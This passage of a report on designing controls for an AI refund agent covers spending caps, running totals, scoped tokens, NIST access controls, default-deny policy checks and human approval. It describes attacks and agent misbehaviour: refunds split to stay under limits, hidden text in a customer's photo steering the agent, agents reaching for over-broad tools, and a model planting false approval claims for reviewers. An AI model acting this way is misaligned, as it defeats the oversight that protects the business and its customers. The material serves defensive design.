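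Credits also need a daily cap. At ten times the present volume, they will cost about $4,000 a day, and counting them toward the refund cap would leave only $2,200 of it unused. Quillfield therefore caps credits separately at $5,000 a day, which raises the most the agent can give away in 24 hours to $35,000.

These caps don't catch small, steady errors. If 5% of the automatic refunds were wrong, Quillfield would lose $1,190 a day, or about $36,000 a month, and the daily total would still look normal.

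### Split claims and running totals

A customer wants $400 back for a stand mixer. A $100 cap on each refund would stop a single refund of $400, but both the cap and the payment processor would allow four partial refunds of $100.

An agent can keep every transaction within its limit and still exceed the limit on the total. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *cumulative sum violation*. In the paper's example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 per purchase without approval and $250 a day in total. It makes three purchases of $90 and spends $270. Checking each purchase more accurately wouldn't help, because each one is within the $100 limit. The company needs a separate check on the total. The paper's examples are invented, so they don't show how often this happens, but the same arithmetic applies to refunds.

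The agent could split a claim even when the customer is honest. *“The AI decided” is not an answer* (RG, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that can't give a $150 refund and offers three $50 store credits instead. An agent that tries to satisfy customers could plausibly do this. RG, who founded the customer support software company Richpanel, recommends one shared budget for refunds, credits and free replacements.

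*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in an experiment by another vendor. Six models each received a request for an immediate $1,200 refund ten times. The correct response was to pass the request to a person and pay nothing. Without a limit outside the model, a refund went through in 54 of 60 trials. With a simulated version of the vendor's product, which limited each refund to $500, no refund exceeded that amount, but in nine trials the agent paid $500 that the customer hadn't asked for. Only one attempt in the 60 trials went over the limit and had to be blocked, so the test is better evidence of how models behave near a limit than of how well the limit holds. A limit of $500 per refund also wouldn't have stopped an agent from paying the full $1,200 in three parts.

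Quillfield therefore adds two limits to its daily caps. Without a person's approval, the agent can give back no more than $100 on any one order and no more than $200 to any one customer in 30 days. Refunds, credits and waived fees all count toward both limits, whichever tool or conversation they came from, as does anything staff have already paid. If the policy check counted only the current conversation, a customer could reset the total by opening a new chat.

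Stripe's approval rules can use the amount of a refund, who requested it, and the number of requests in a period, but Stripe lists no condition for the total amount of refunds. Quillfield would have to track the totals in its own policy check. Some payment products do offer limits on totals. Ripple, a payments company, lets customers combine a limit per withdrawal, a limit over a rolling period and a lifetime limit on the same wallet.

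Running totals can still fail in several ways:

- Two requests can arrive at the same moment, before either appears in the total. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for payments by AI agents, counts money reserved for unfinished payments as if the agent had already spent it.
- One permissive rule can override the others. AESP approves a payment if any one of an agent's policies allows it. If Quillfield wrote each cap as a separate policy in such a system, a $90 refund could pass the $100 rule even though the customer had already reached $200. Quillfield needs every cap to allow the payment.
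- The amount can change after the check. A $96 pan is under the limit, but a later step might add $9 for shipping and pay $105. The policy check has to test the final amount.
- The agent can influence the count. Suppose a person has to review any customer with three damage claims in 90 days, and the agent decides that two of the claims are duplicates. The customer now has two claims and avoids review. Kurady and colleagues recommend recounting from the original records instead of relying on a figure that earlier steps have altered.

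A fraud group with 100 accounts could still collect $200 a month on each, or $20,000 in total, without exceeding any of Quillfield's limits. Kurady and colleagues acknowledge that record-keeping cannot correct a total that leaves out a customer's other accounts. Quillfield can link accounts that share a card, an address or a device, but it will miss some and will sometimes link two honest people who live together.

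### What tight limits cost honest customers

Every limit that stops a false claim will also stop some valid ones. Suppose a faulty batch of kettles leads 400 customers to ask for $64 each on the same day. Their claims come to $25,600, but the daily cap has room for only $6,200 beyond normal refunds. About 300 customers would have to wait for money Quillfield owes them. A manager should be able to approve the whole batch at once, so that Quillfield doesn't have to permanently raise the daily cap.

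When a request reaches the agent's cap, the agent should normally send it to a person. It shouldn't tell the customer that she isn't entitled to a refund just because of the cap. The worst outcome is a cap with no person to handle the requests that reach it. Hindustan Times' *‘AI won’* reports a customer's complaint that a chatbot kept him waiting for 20 minutes over an ₹820 refund (less than $10) for a wrong order, with no way to contact a person. The newspaper didn't verify his account. For amounts that small, a long dispute could easily cost the company more in lost business than the refund.

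Fixed rules about customers can be unfair too. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents that remember earlier cases, includes two opposite mistakes. In one, an agent recommends paying claims below 15 to 20 yuan (roughly $2 to $3) without investigation, which invites many small false claims. In the other, it recommends automatically refusing requests for a refund without a return from anyone who has sent back more than 15% of their purchases, which punishes customers who may have received more broken goods. Quillfield's automatic class avoids the first mistake because the policy check still looks up every order. To avoid the second, Quillfield can use a high return rate as a reason for a person to review a claim, but never as a reason to refuse it.

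Customers' own AI agents will probably make tight refund limits harder to keep. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* describes a San Francisco mother who used to skip some returns because they were too much trouble. Her agent now handles them and has recovered $250. ConsumerAffairs' *Could AI help you in your encounters with customer service?* reports a survey of 1,000 US consumers in which 58% said they would be more likely to push back after a refusal if they were using AI. Capacity, which sells customer service automation, ran the survey, and people don't always do what they say they will. But only 221 extra requests a day at the usual $28 would use up the room under Quillfield's daily cap. If valid claims rise by that much, Quillfield will have to raise the cap or have staff handle the excess.

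## Giving the agent its own identity and the narrowest permissions

Quillfield's caps work only if every refund goes through the policy check. If the agent's software held Quillfield's payment processor key, anyone who obtained that key could send refunds straight to the processor, bypassing the caps in Quillfield's code. Quillfield therefore has to decide which credentials the agent uses, what they allow, and which software holds the processor key.

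### How shared logins and permanent keys hide who paid

The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it an employee's login. Suppose an agent shares a support clerk's account, and a $92 refund is issued from that account for a $64 kettle. The payment record shows the clerk's name whether she, the agent or a thief with her password made the mistake. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* describes the same problem in government systems, where a log can show which employee's account was active but not whether the employee or an agent acted.

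NIST's August 27, 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* calls credential sharing a bad idea in all contexts because it destroys accountability. The problem is worst in fields such as finance that depend on *non-repudiation*, meaning evidence strong enough that nobody can credibly deny a transaction they carried out. With a shared login, the clerk can deny issuing the $92 refund, Quillfield can't prove that she did, and every correct refund under her name becomes doubtful too.

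Permanent keys cause a similar problem. An *API key* is a secret string that one program sends to another to gain access. NIST points out that a static key doesn't prove identity, because any person or program that has it can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. An attacker with Quillfield's processor key could refund any order, and the processor's records would show only that the requests came with Quillfield's key. Some processors offer restricted keys, but a key that allows refunds usually allows any refund.

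A separate identity doesn't prevent a *confused deputy* attack, in which someone without authority tricks a trusted program into using its own authority. A refund agent is an obvious target because it can start payments and customers can't. The six agencies' guidance of May 2026 includes such a case, and according to Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, it warns that the attack produces "audit logs that appear legitimate". Quillfield therefore has to limit what the agent can do for each customer as well as give it its own identity.

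### What the four controls require

Four SP 800-53 controls cover most of this work. Quillfield set the review intervals in the table, which NIST leaves open.

| Control | What the text requires | What it means for the agent | Evidence for an assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-2, account management | Define permitted account types, assign managers, approve new accounts, monitor and review them, and disable those no longer needed | The agent has an account that no person uses. The head of support manages it and reviews it every three months | The approved request, the latest review, and a list of every account and key that can move money |
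| AC-3, access enforcement | Enforce the approved access rights | Software refuses anything outside the agent's approved rights, whatever text the model generates | Refusals from live tests with the agent's own credentials, such as a refund on another customer's order |
| AC-6, least privilege | Allow users, and processes acting for them, only the access their assigned tasks need | The agent can read one customer's orders and request the approved types of refund and credit | A comparison of the permissions the agent has with those it used in the past three months |
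| IA-9, service identification and authentication | Uniquely identify and authenticate chosen services and applications before communicating with them | The agent's application and the refund service each prove their identity to the other | Rejected test requests with a missing token, an expired one, and one meant for another service |

Assessors can examine documents, interview people or test the system. For AC-3 they should insist on a test, because a written rule doesn't show that any software enforces it. A sentence in the agent's instructions isn't enforcement either. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance in which specialists from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warn that instructions can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden".

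None of NIST's three baselines includes IA-9, so a company could apply the whole moderate baseline without implementing it. Quillfield adds it because the agent's requests reach the refund service as messages between programs, with no person logging in.

The moderate baseline includes several enhancements to AC-6. Under AC-6(1), Quillfield has to authorise specific people or roles to use security functions, such as the screen for changing caps. AC-6(5) restricts privileged accounts to chosen people or roles, and Quillfield does not include the agent among them. AC-6(7) requires Quillfield to review privileges regularly and remove any that are no longer needed.

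AC-6(10) requires a system to stop non-privileged users from executing privileged functions. Quillfield should treat a customer in the chat as a non-privileged user. If she can persuade the agent to raise a cap, the system fails AC-6(10), even though she never logged in to anything restricted.

A further enhancement, AC-6(8), which isn't in any baseline, prevents chosen software from running with higher privileges than the person using it. Quillfield can't apply it fully, because customers can't issue their own refunds, but it can let the agent read only the data that the customer could see in her own account.

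AC-2(3), also in the moderate baseline, requires an organisation to disable accounts that have expired or gone unused for a set period. The account from Quillfield's shadow run is easy to forget. NIST warns that an agent may find such orphaned credentials and use them to extend its access, even when its own permissions are strict.

### A separate identity and a short-lived token

Quillfield can replace the shared login with a *token*, a short signed message that one program presents to another as proof of who is asking and what they may do. When a customer signs in and opens the support chat, Quillfield's login service issues a token for that conversation. In simplified form it contains:

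```
{"issuer": "quillfield-login",
 "audience": "refund-service",
 "customer": "7719",
 "acting_for_customer": "refund-agent",
 "may": ["request_refund", "request_credit"],
 "issued": "14:02", "expires": "14:17"}
```

The audience field limits the token to one service, so a thief couldn't use it to open the customer database. The token identifies both the customer and the agent, which lets Quillfield tell the agent's refunds from a clerk's. Each token lasts 15 minutes, but the name "refund-agent" stays the same. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft internet standard, requires a unique identifier for every agent and expects it to remain stable because access decisions and audit records depend on it.

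The ordinary application around the model attaches the token to each request. The token never enters the model's input, so prompt injection can't make the model reveal it. If someone stole a token anyway, they could use it for at most 15 minutes and for only one customer, and they would still face the policy check and its $200 limit per customer. Quillfield can reduce the risk further with Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), one of the methods NIST recommends. DPoP requires the sender to prove that it holds a particular secret key, so a copied token is useless by itself.

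Many payment processors still identify a company by a permanent key. Quillfield must have that key but can keep it in the refund service, a small program that only runs the policy check. The agent's application can request a refund from this service but can't read the key or contact the processor.

NIST (2026) published final guidance on protecting tokens, Interagency Report (IR) 8587, on September 15. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, reports that it explicitly applies to tokens used by AI agents. The main recommendations for Quillfield are:

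- Access tokens should last no more than an hour, and services must reject expired ones.
- Every token must have an audience field, and a service that receives a token without one must reject it.
- Nobody should write tokens to logs.
- A moderate-impact system should replace its signing keys at least once a year. It should keep them in hardware-backed or isolated storage, never permanently on the servers that use them.

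The signing key needs this protection because anyone who steals it can create valid-looking tokens for any customer. In one of the incidents behind the guidance, foreign attackers forged tokens with a stolen Microsoft signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency.

Quillfield can rent its login service from a cloud provider, which then protects the signing keys. But Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) notes that customers remain responsible for configuring the service, managing access rules and reviewing permissions. Setting an eight-hour token lifetime on a rented service would therefore still be Quillfield's mistake.

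IR 8587 is voluntary and does not fully cover refund agents. It mainly covers tokens signed with one key and checked with another, so the processor's permanent key is outside its main scope. It also excludes the wider risks of agent access, for which NIST and CISA are still preparing guidelines.

The customer's identity is the hardest part to prove. A signed-in customer has shown only that she has the password, and a guest buyer can confirm a code sent to the email address on the order. If a customer gives her password to her own AI agent, Quillfield may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. NIST says work on credentials linking a consumer's agent to its user is still at an early stage. Proving identity matters more for credits than for refunds, because refunds can only go back to the original card.

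### NIST's ten design tenets

On October 27, 2026, NIST set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, each agent should have its own accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should be involved when the stakes are higher. The organisation should keep the agent's permissions separate from the agent's own decisions about what to try. It should also keep a tamper-evident record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter.

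NIST designed the tenets to work together and uses the confused deputy attack as an example. Stopping that attack takes delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions. Suppose a customer hides text in a photo that tells the agent to refund a stranger's order. The token shows the agent is acting only for this customer, and the agent has no tool for reaching other accounts. The rules sit outside the model, where the hidden text can't change them, and ordinary code applies them the same way every time. The attack could still succeed if Quillfield relied on the token alone and the refund service didn't compare it with the order.

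According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that standards and products don't yet fully meet every tenet. An assessor can use the ten tenets to look for gaps in Quillfield's design, but shouldn't expect to find a product that satisfies all of them.

### Least privilege at five levels

NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the concept paper that began this project, asks how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions might not be fully predictable. A refund agent is easier than most. Quillfield has already listed the ways it can give money away, so it can set limits in advance at five levels:

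- *Tools* are the functions the agent can call at all. Quillfield's agent can look up an order, request a refund or credit, waive a fee, cancel an unshipped order and pass the conversation to staff. It has no tool for credit notes, general account changes or database queries.
- *Invocation* is when the agent may use a tool. The application accepts a refund request only after the customer has proved her identity and only in an open conversation. An agent that started paying refunds at 3 a.m. with no customer in the chat would get nothing.
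- *Arguments* are the values the agent supplies with a call. It can choose an order, an item, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. It can't supply the customer's identity or the card, which the refund service takes from the token and the order.
- *Data* is what the agent can read. The order lookup returns only this customer's orders and leaves out card numbers and staff notes about suspected fraud.
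- *Delegation* is the authority the agent can pass to other software. If it asks a delivery-tracking agent where a parcel is, that agent gets a token for reading one tracking record. It can't use the refund agent's token to request money.

The data limit improves security as well as privacy. The specialists from SANS and AWS warn against combining sensitive data, a way to communicate with outsiders, and exposure to untrusted text in one agent. A support agent can hardly avoid any of the three, because it has to read orders, answer customers and accept whatever they write. Quillfield can still make the combination much less dangerous, because an agent that can read only one customer's records and write only to that customer has very little to leak.

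### What happens when an agent has a broader tool than it needs

Quillfield might consider giving the agent a general account-editing tool for emergencies and telling it to use the refund tool first. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents follow that kind of preference in 544 scenarios across eight fields, including business, healthcare and databases. Each scenario gave the agent three tools with narrow access and three with broad access. Two models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task by itself, so no agent needed a broad one.

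The researchers then made the narrow tools return temporary faults, such as connection errors. They counted how often an agent used a broad tool within five turns before trying all the narrow ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. In the business scenarios, which included finance and online shopping, Claude 4.6 Sonnet never did it and GPT-5.2 did it in 9.2%.

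GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only five scenarios. It chose one in 13 more after trying one narrow tool, and in another 35 after trying two. Without the faults, the test would have missed about 90% of these cases.

Instructions to prefer narrow tools helped, but less so once the narrow tools began to fail. General safety training didn't reliably help. One method sharply reduced a Qwen model's harmful behaviour, but the model's use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, and reduced Qwen3-8B's use of broad tools to 27%.

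These were simulations with small sets of interchangeable tools, and newer models may choose better. Switching to a broad tool after two connection errors is sometimes reasonable, but it is dangerous for refunds. If the processor accepted the refund before the connection failed, and the agent then added the same amount by editing the account, the second payment might avoid the refund caps. Quillfield can prevent this by never giving the agent the account-editing tool.

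### The policy check, step by step

The limits come together in the refund service. Its policy check follows a *default-deny* rule, which means it refuses anything that no rule expressly permits. The specialists from SANS and AWS consider this the most critical design pattern for agent security. For each refund request, the check works as follows:

1. Authenticate the request. Verify the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry, and refuse the request if any of them is wrong.
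2. Match the customer to the order. Take the customer's identity from the token, never from the model's text, and refuse if the order belongs to someone else.
3. Look up the *request key*, a unique label for this claim. If the service has already permitted or held a request with the same key, return the current status of that request and stop.
4. Read the refundable balance from the ledger. This is the amount the customer paid for the item, less anything Quillfield has already refunded or reserved for a pending refund. Refuse if the request is for more, or if the customer is disputing the payment through her bank.
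5. Test eligibility under the refund policy, using facts such as the delivery date. Refuse if a rule excludes the claim, and hold it for a person if a necessary fact is missing.
6. Test every cap and, in the same database operation, store the request key and reserve the amount. If any cap would be exceeded, hold the request for a person.
7. If the request has passed every test, permit it and send the refund to the processor with the same request key.

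If the ledger or the order system doesn't respond, the check holds the request. Otherwise an attacker could bypass the limits by overloading one of those systems.

The application creates the request key from the order, the item and the customer's claim number, because the model might generate a new key at each attempt. Step 3 comes before the ledger test because, if a retry reached the ledger first, the test would find the money already refunded and refuse the request. The agent might then tell a customer who had been paid that she hadn't.

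Credits need a different key because step 4 has no original payment to compare them with. Quillfield uses the order and the reason as the key, so a second credit request for the same late delivery returns the first result, even in a new chat.

For example, a customer paid $80, including shipping, for a stockpot that arrived with a dented base. At 14:06 the agent requests a full refund. Her token expires in 11 minutes, the order is hers, and the request key is new. The ledger shows one card payment of $80, with no refund or dispute. The carrier delivered the pot six days ago, and Quillfield accepts damage claims for 30 days.

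The refund would bring the total refunded on the order to $80, under the $100 cap. Her 30-day total would rise from $28 to $108, under the $200 cap. Automatic refunds over the past 24 hours would rise from $21,450 to $21,530, under the $30,000 cap, and this would be the 37th refund of the hour, under the limit of 60. The check reserves the $80, permits the refund and sends it to the processor.

If the connection drops before the processor's confirmation arrives, the application resends the request with the same key, and the check finds the pending refund instead of starting another. The service then checks the refund's status with the processor. Many processors also detect a repeated key and return their original response, which protects Quillfield if its own record fails. If the customer had already received $135 that month, her total would reach $215 and the check would hold the request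 for a person to review.

A strict check also blocks valid claims. A woman who received the stockpot as a wedding present isn't the buyer, so her request fails at step 2. The same thing happens if a customer signs in with a different email address from the one she used at checkout. If the check wrongly stopped 2% of the 850 small requests a day, sending those 17 to staff would add about 11% to the 150 requests that people already decide. Quillfield should measure this during the shadow run by counting the requests that the check stops but staff would have paid.

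Quillfield can use existing tools for part of this. Help Net Security names Cedar and Open Policy Agent as tools for running such rules at scale. Progent, a research system that Yang and colleagues cite, lets developers write rules about which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. These systems can enforce a $100 limit on refunds, but Quillfield still has to supply correct totals from its ledger. The number of honest customers they block depends mostly on Quillfield's rules and data, so an error rate from another company's tests would be a poor predictor of Quillfield's own.

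### Whether permissions can control judgement

A reader objected in a comment under NIST's August post, "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." The objection is partly right, as the stockpot case shows. Every fact that the policy check verified was correct, but the check couldn't detect whether the customer had dropped the pot herself. The agent could believe many claims like hers without breaching its permissions.

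Permissions are still useful despite this objection. They stop the agent from refunding a stranger's order or sending money to a new card, however badly it reasons. They also limit the damage from each wrong decision.

Quillfield can move some decisions out of the model. Ordinary code can check whether an order has shipped, or compare two dates to see whether a parcel arrived late. For these requests the agent only has to understand what the customer wants, and the policy check can do the rest using Quillfield's own records. Damage claims still need a person or a model to judge a photo and the customer's account of what happened.

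Another commenter points out that a company grants authority at one moment, but the agent may later switch tools, reach new data or hand work to another agent. Each permission can be valid while the work drifts from its original purpose. Quillfield's design partly addresses this by rerunning the whole check for every refund, so permission for the stockpot doesn't carry over to the next item. But if a customer followed a genuine complaint about one dented pot with three invented complaints, the refunds would still pass the check as long as the customer had bought all four items and the total stayed under the caps. To catch this, someone has to read the conversation and judge the claims, before or after Quillfield pays.

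## Requiring a person's approval

Quillfield's policy check can't determine whether a customer dented her stockpot herself. The agent makes that judgement for refunds within its caps, and a person decides the rest before any money is paid out. SP 800-53 has two controls for such arrangements, and NIST wrote both with people in mind.

### Separation of duties and dual authorisation

Under AC-5, *separation of duties*, an organisation must document the "duties of individuals requiring separation" (quoted from The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5*) and set access rights that keep those duties apart. A dishonest employee would then need an accomplice. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists AC-5 in the moderate and high baselines, so Quillfield has to apply it.

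AC-3(2), *dual authorisation*, requires two authorised people to approve a chosen action before the system carries it out. It isn't in any NIST baseline. NIST suggests rotating this duty among people to reduce the risk of collusion. It also advises caution where public safety depends on an immediate response, which is unlikely to matter for refunds.

Under AC-5, one person can approve a refund alone if she didn't request it and can't change the rules that apply to it. Under AC-3(2), two people have to approve the same refund. Quillfield applies AC-5 to every held refund and saves AC-3(2) for approving many refunds at once, such as $25,600 for a faulty batch of kettles. It documents the duties like this:

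| Duty | Who has it | What that person can't also do |
|---|---|---|
| Request a refund | The agent or a support clerk | Approve the same refund |
| Approve or refuse a held refund | Trained reviewers in support | Edit caps or approval rules |
| Edit caps and approval rules | Finance manager | Approve refunds |
| Check the audit records | Company accountant | Any of the above |

The ban on approving one's own request stops a clerk from refunding a friend's order without anyone else seeing it. It is just as important to bar people who can edit the rules from approving refunds, because they could otherwise raise the $100 limit, let a refund through and lower the limit again without a second person checking either the change or the payment.

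Quillfield has to check these bans across all its systems. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* notes that violations can span several systems. A reviewer with no editing rights in the refund service might still have an old administrator login at the payment processor.

### Whether a second model counts as a second person

Having one model propose a refund and another approve it doesn't plainly satisfy AC-3(2), because NIST's explanation calls for "two authorized individuals". A company can question or discipline an employee who approves a bad refund, but it can't hold a model responsible. By the same reading, an agent and one clerk count as only one individual.

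Two models can also fail together if both read the customer's message, because hidden text that misleads one may also mislead the other, especially if they come from the same developer.

A second model can still be a useful filter. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through 18 scripted actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In one version, a model reviewed each action first. It sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who still approved 46.1% of them.

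Quillfield could therefore let a second model hold a refund that the policy check would have allowed, but it shouldn't let that model release a refund that is waiting for a person's approval.

### Stripe's approval rules

According to Stripe's *API keys*, a company can mark a restricted key as belonging to an autonomous agent when it creates the key. The company's approval rules then apply to that key automatically.

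Each rule covers one kind of action, such as creating a refund. An administrator can set conditions on the amount, the requester and the rate of requests, and combine them with "and" or "or". If an action meets the conditions, the rule either holds it for a reviewer or blocks it.

Suppose an agent requests a $140 refund and a rule requires approval for refunds above $100. Stripe returns an `approval_required` error and creates an approval request. If a designated reviewer approves it, the refund goes ahead without another call from the agent. If the reviewer denies it, no refund is issued. Nobody can approve their own request, and requests not approved within 14 days expire.

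Several details could cause trouble for a refund agent:

- The error means "waiting", but a model could treat it as a fault and try again, or tell the customer that Quillfield has refused. The application should turn it into a plain status, and the request key should stop a second attempt from creating a second approval request.
- Stripe lets a company choose reviewers by name or by role, but emails only those it has named. If Quillfield assigned the whole support role, a request could expire before anyone noticed it. Fourteen days is also far too long for a customer to wait, so Quillfield sets its own deadline of one working day.
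- Only one active rule can apply to a given action. A company can't use one refund rule to hold amounts above $100 for support and another to send amounts above $500 to finance.
- Administrators can edit the rules, and a company can also choose administrators as reviewers, which would combine two duties that Quillfield separates. Stripe can hold changes to the rules themselves for a second person, and Quillfield should turn that on.

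Stripe's default rules hold an agent's refunds for approval but not its credit notes or balance changes, so an agent that issues credits needs additional rules. With Quillfield's limits, one rule would hold balance changes above $20 and another would block credit notes. But Stripe can hold only credits that exist in Stripe, and Quillfield keeps its credits in its own account system, where only the policy check can stop them.

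Stripe's two pages also differ on what the defaults include. The page on keys mentions "account configuration changes", but the detailed list on the approvals page does not include them. A company should check the active rules in its own account before relying on either description.

Quillfield would still need its own approval queue because Stripe's conditions don't cover a customer's total refunds. Stripe's rules would be a second barrier in case the policy check failed. The refund service could use an agent's key for automatic refunds, so that Stripe blocks any above $100, and a separate key for refunds that a person has approved. With a single key, Stripe would stop refunds above $100 again after a person had approved them.

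Other processors have similar features. Checkout.com's *Configure account rules* describes an approval step for refunds above a threshold that the company sets.

A business with one employee can use Stripe's two-party approval too, because Stripe treats the agent's key as a separate actor. The employee can check what the agent proposes, but this isn't dual authorisation as NIST defines it.

### The reviewers' workload

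At the combined company, 150 of the 1,000 daily refund requests go to a person. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes 7.5 hours a day, and reviewing all 1,000 would take 50 hours. If a reviewer can do six hours of careful work in a shift, the company needs two people on duty to review 150 requests and would need nine to review all 1,000.

The 7.5 hours exclude some work. If the policy check wrongly stopped 17 small requests a day, reviewing them would add about 50 minutes. Dual authorisation for the 30 requests above $500 would add another 1.5 hours. On the day of the faulty kettles, 300 extra requests would take 15 hours unless two people approved them as a batch.

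Reviewing the 850 small requests permanently is hard to justify. It would take 42.5 hours a day, or about $1,060 in wages at an assumed $25 an hour. If 5% of those refunds were wrong, the mistakes would cost $1,190 a day. Reviewers would have to catch nearly 90% of them to cover their wages.

Reviewers who don't read the requests can also work much faster than three minutes each. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw only a short description took a median of 16 seconds per decision. At that speed, one person could clear all 1,000 of Quillfield's requests in about four and a half hours. But those volunteers approved 55% of the actions they should have denied.

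### Evidence of approval fatigue

NIST warns that people who receive frequent requests learn to approve them without reading. It compares this with an attack in which someone with a stolen password triggers repeated login prompts until the account owner taps "approve" to stop them. Approving by habit also weakens accountability. Quillfield's records, for example, would show that a named reviewer approved a $400 refund she had never considered.

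The largest direct test of human approval comes from software development. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check by a model blocked 89% of the same commands.

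Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. A reviewer whose job is to examine refunds should do better than 13.6%, but with two reviewers on duty, each would also see about 75 requests a day, most of them valid.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in real work over seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient overall. The agents may have improved, in which case some of the extra approvals were justified.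 The researchers had no direct measure of code quality and don't claim to have shown the cause.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study, describes software practitioners clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 of 290 user reports involved people who had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

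People who see fewer approval prompts don't necessarily review them more carefully. When Yan's participants were asked to approve or reject each of 18 actions, they approved 40.3% of those that went beyond the task, including a $25 airport lounge pass in about a third of cases. Another group set its own rules first and saw only 10.9 prompts on average, but approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope actions it was asked about. Perhaps these participants assumed that their rules had already removed the risky ones. The session was too short for us to learn much about fatigue over a working day.

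*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's attention as limited. In the model, sending more actions to a person improves safety until fatigue outweighs the benefit, so the safest share is below 100%. That is no reason to think 15% is right for Quillfield, which has to measure its own reviewers' performance to find the right share.

### The case for approving every payment at first

Before launch, Quillfield doesn't know how often its agent is wrong, so a $100 automatic limit would be a guess. Having a person approve every payment keeps Quillfield from losing money on that guess. Each of the person's decisions also adds a case to the record of what the agent gets right.

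Quillfield can manage the workload if it starts before the merger. It now receives about 100 refund requests a day, which would take five hours to review. Its 20 support staff already decide all of these requests, so the change would add to their work only if checking the agent's proposal took longer than handling the request themselves.

However, the approvals would make the agent look better than it is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes *automation bias*, in which people over-trust automated results and stop forming their own view. A clerk who sees the proposal "approve $64, arrived damaged" may agree with a decision she wouldn't have reached alone. In a shadow run, staff can decide before they see the agent's proposal, so their agreement is better evidence that the agent is right.

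Quillfield should therefore measure accuracy in the shadow run, then have a person approve every payment for a limited period. It should decide in advance what evidence would end that period. Otherwise the approvals could continue for years because nobody wants to be the one who stopped them, and by then the reviewers would have seen thousands of routine refunds.

### What a reviewer needs to see

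Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens, with 20 people using each. The share of forbidden actions that people approved fell as the screens showed more:

| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
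| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The last step, which only reorganised those facts, may have helped too, but the study was too small to rule out that it had no effect. People using the fuller screens also refused slightly more legitimate actions, which at Quillfield would mean refusing customers it owed money.

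For a refund, the facts come from several systems. Suppose the customer with the dented $80 stockpot has already received $135 this month, so the policy check holds her request. Her reviewer should see:

| Item | What it shows | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pending action | Refund $80 to the original card | The exact request waiting in the refund service |
| Reason for the hold | 30-day total would reach $215, above the $200 limit | Policy check |
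| Payment and delivery | One payment of $80, no dispute, delivery six days ago | Ledger and carrier |
| Policy clause | "We refund items damaged in transit if you report the damage within 30 days." | Approved refund policy, word for word |
| Earlier refunds | Kettle $64, baking dish $43, mugs $28, all for damage | Ledger |
| Customer's claim | Her message and photo | Conversation |
| Agent's reason | "Dent looks like rough handling by the carrier" (unverified) | Model |

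The screen should show the combined effect above the buttons: "Approving pays $80 and brings this customer to four damage refunds in 30 days, $215 in all." Ordinary code should generate this sentence from the ledger. The reviewer should judge what the pattern means, because four damaged parcels might be a sign of fraud or of a careless carrier. If the carrier's record is missing, the screen should show that too.

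The agent's reason is labelled "unverified" because it is only text that a model produced. An attacker who can influence the model can make it write "finance has already approved this". Stripe lets an application attach a reason to an approval request, so the same false sentence could reach a reviewer that way. Hossain and colleagues built their screen from a separate record of events, never from the agent's own account.

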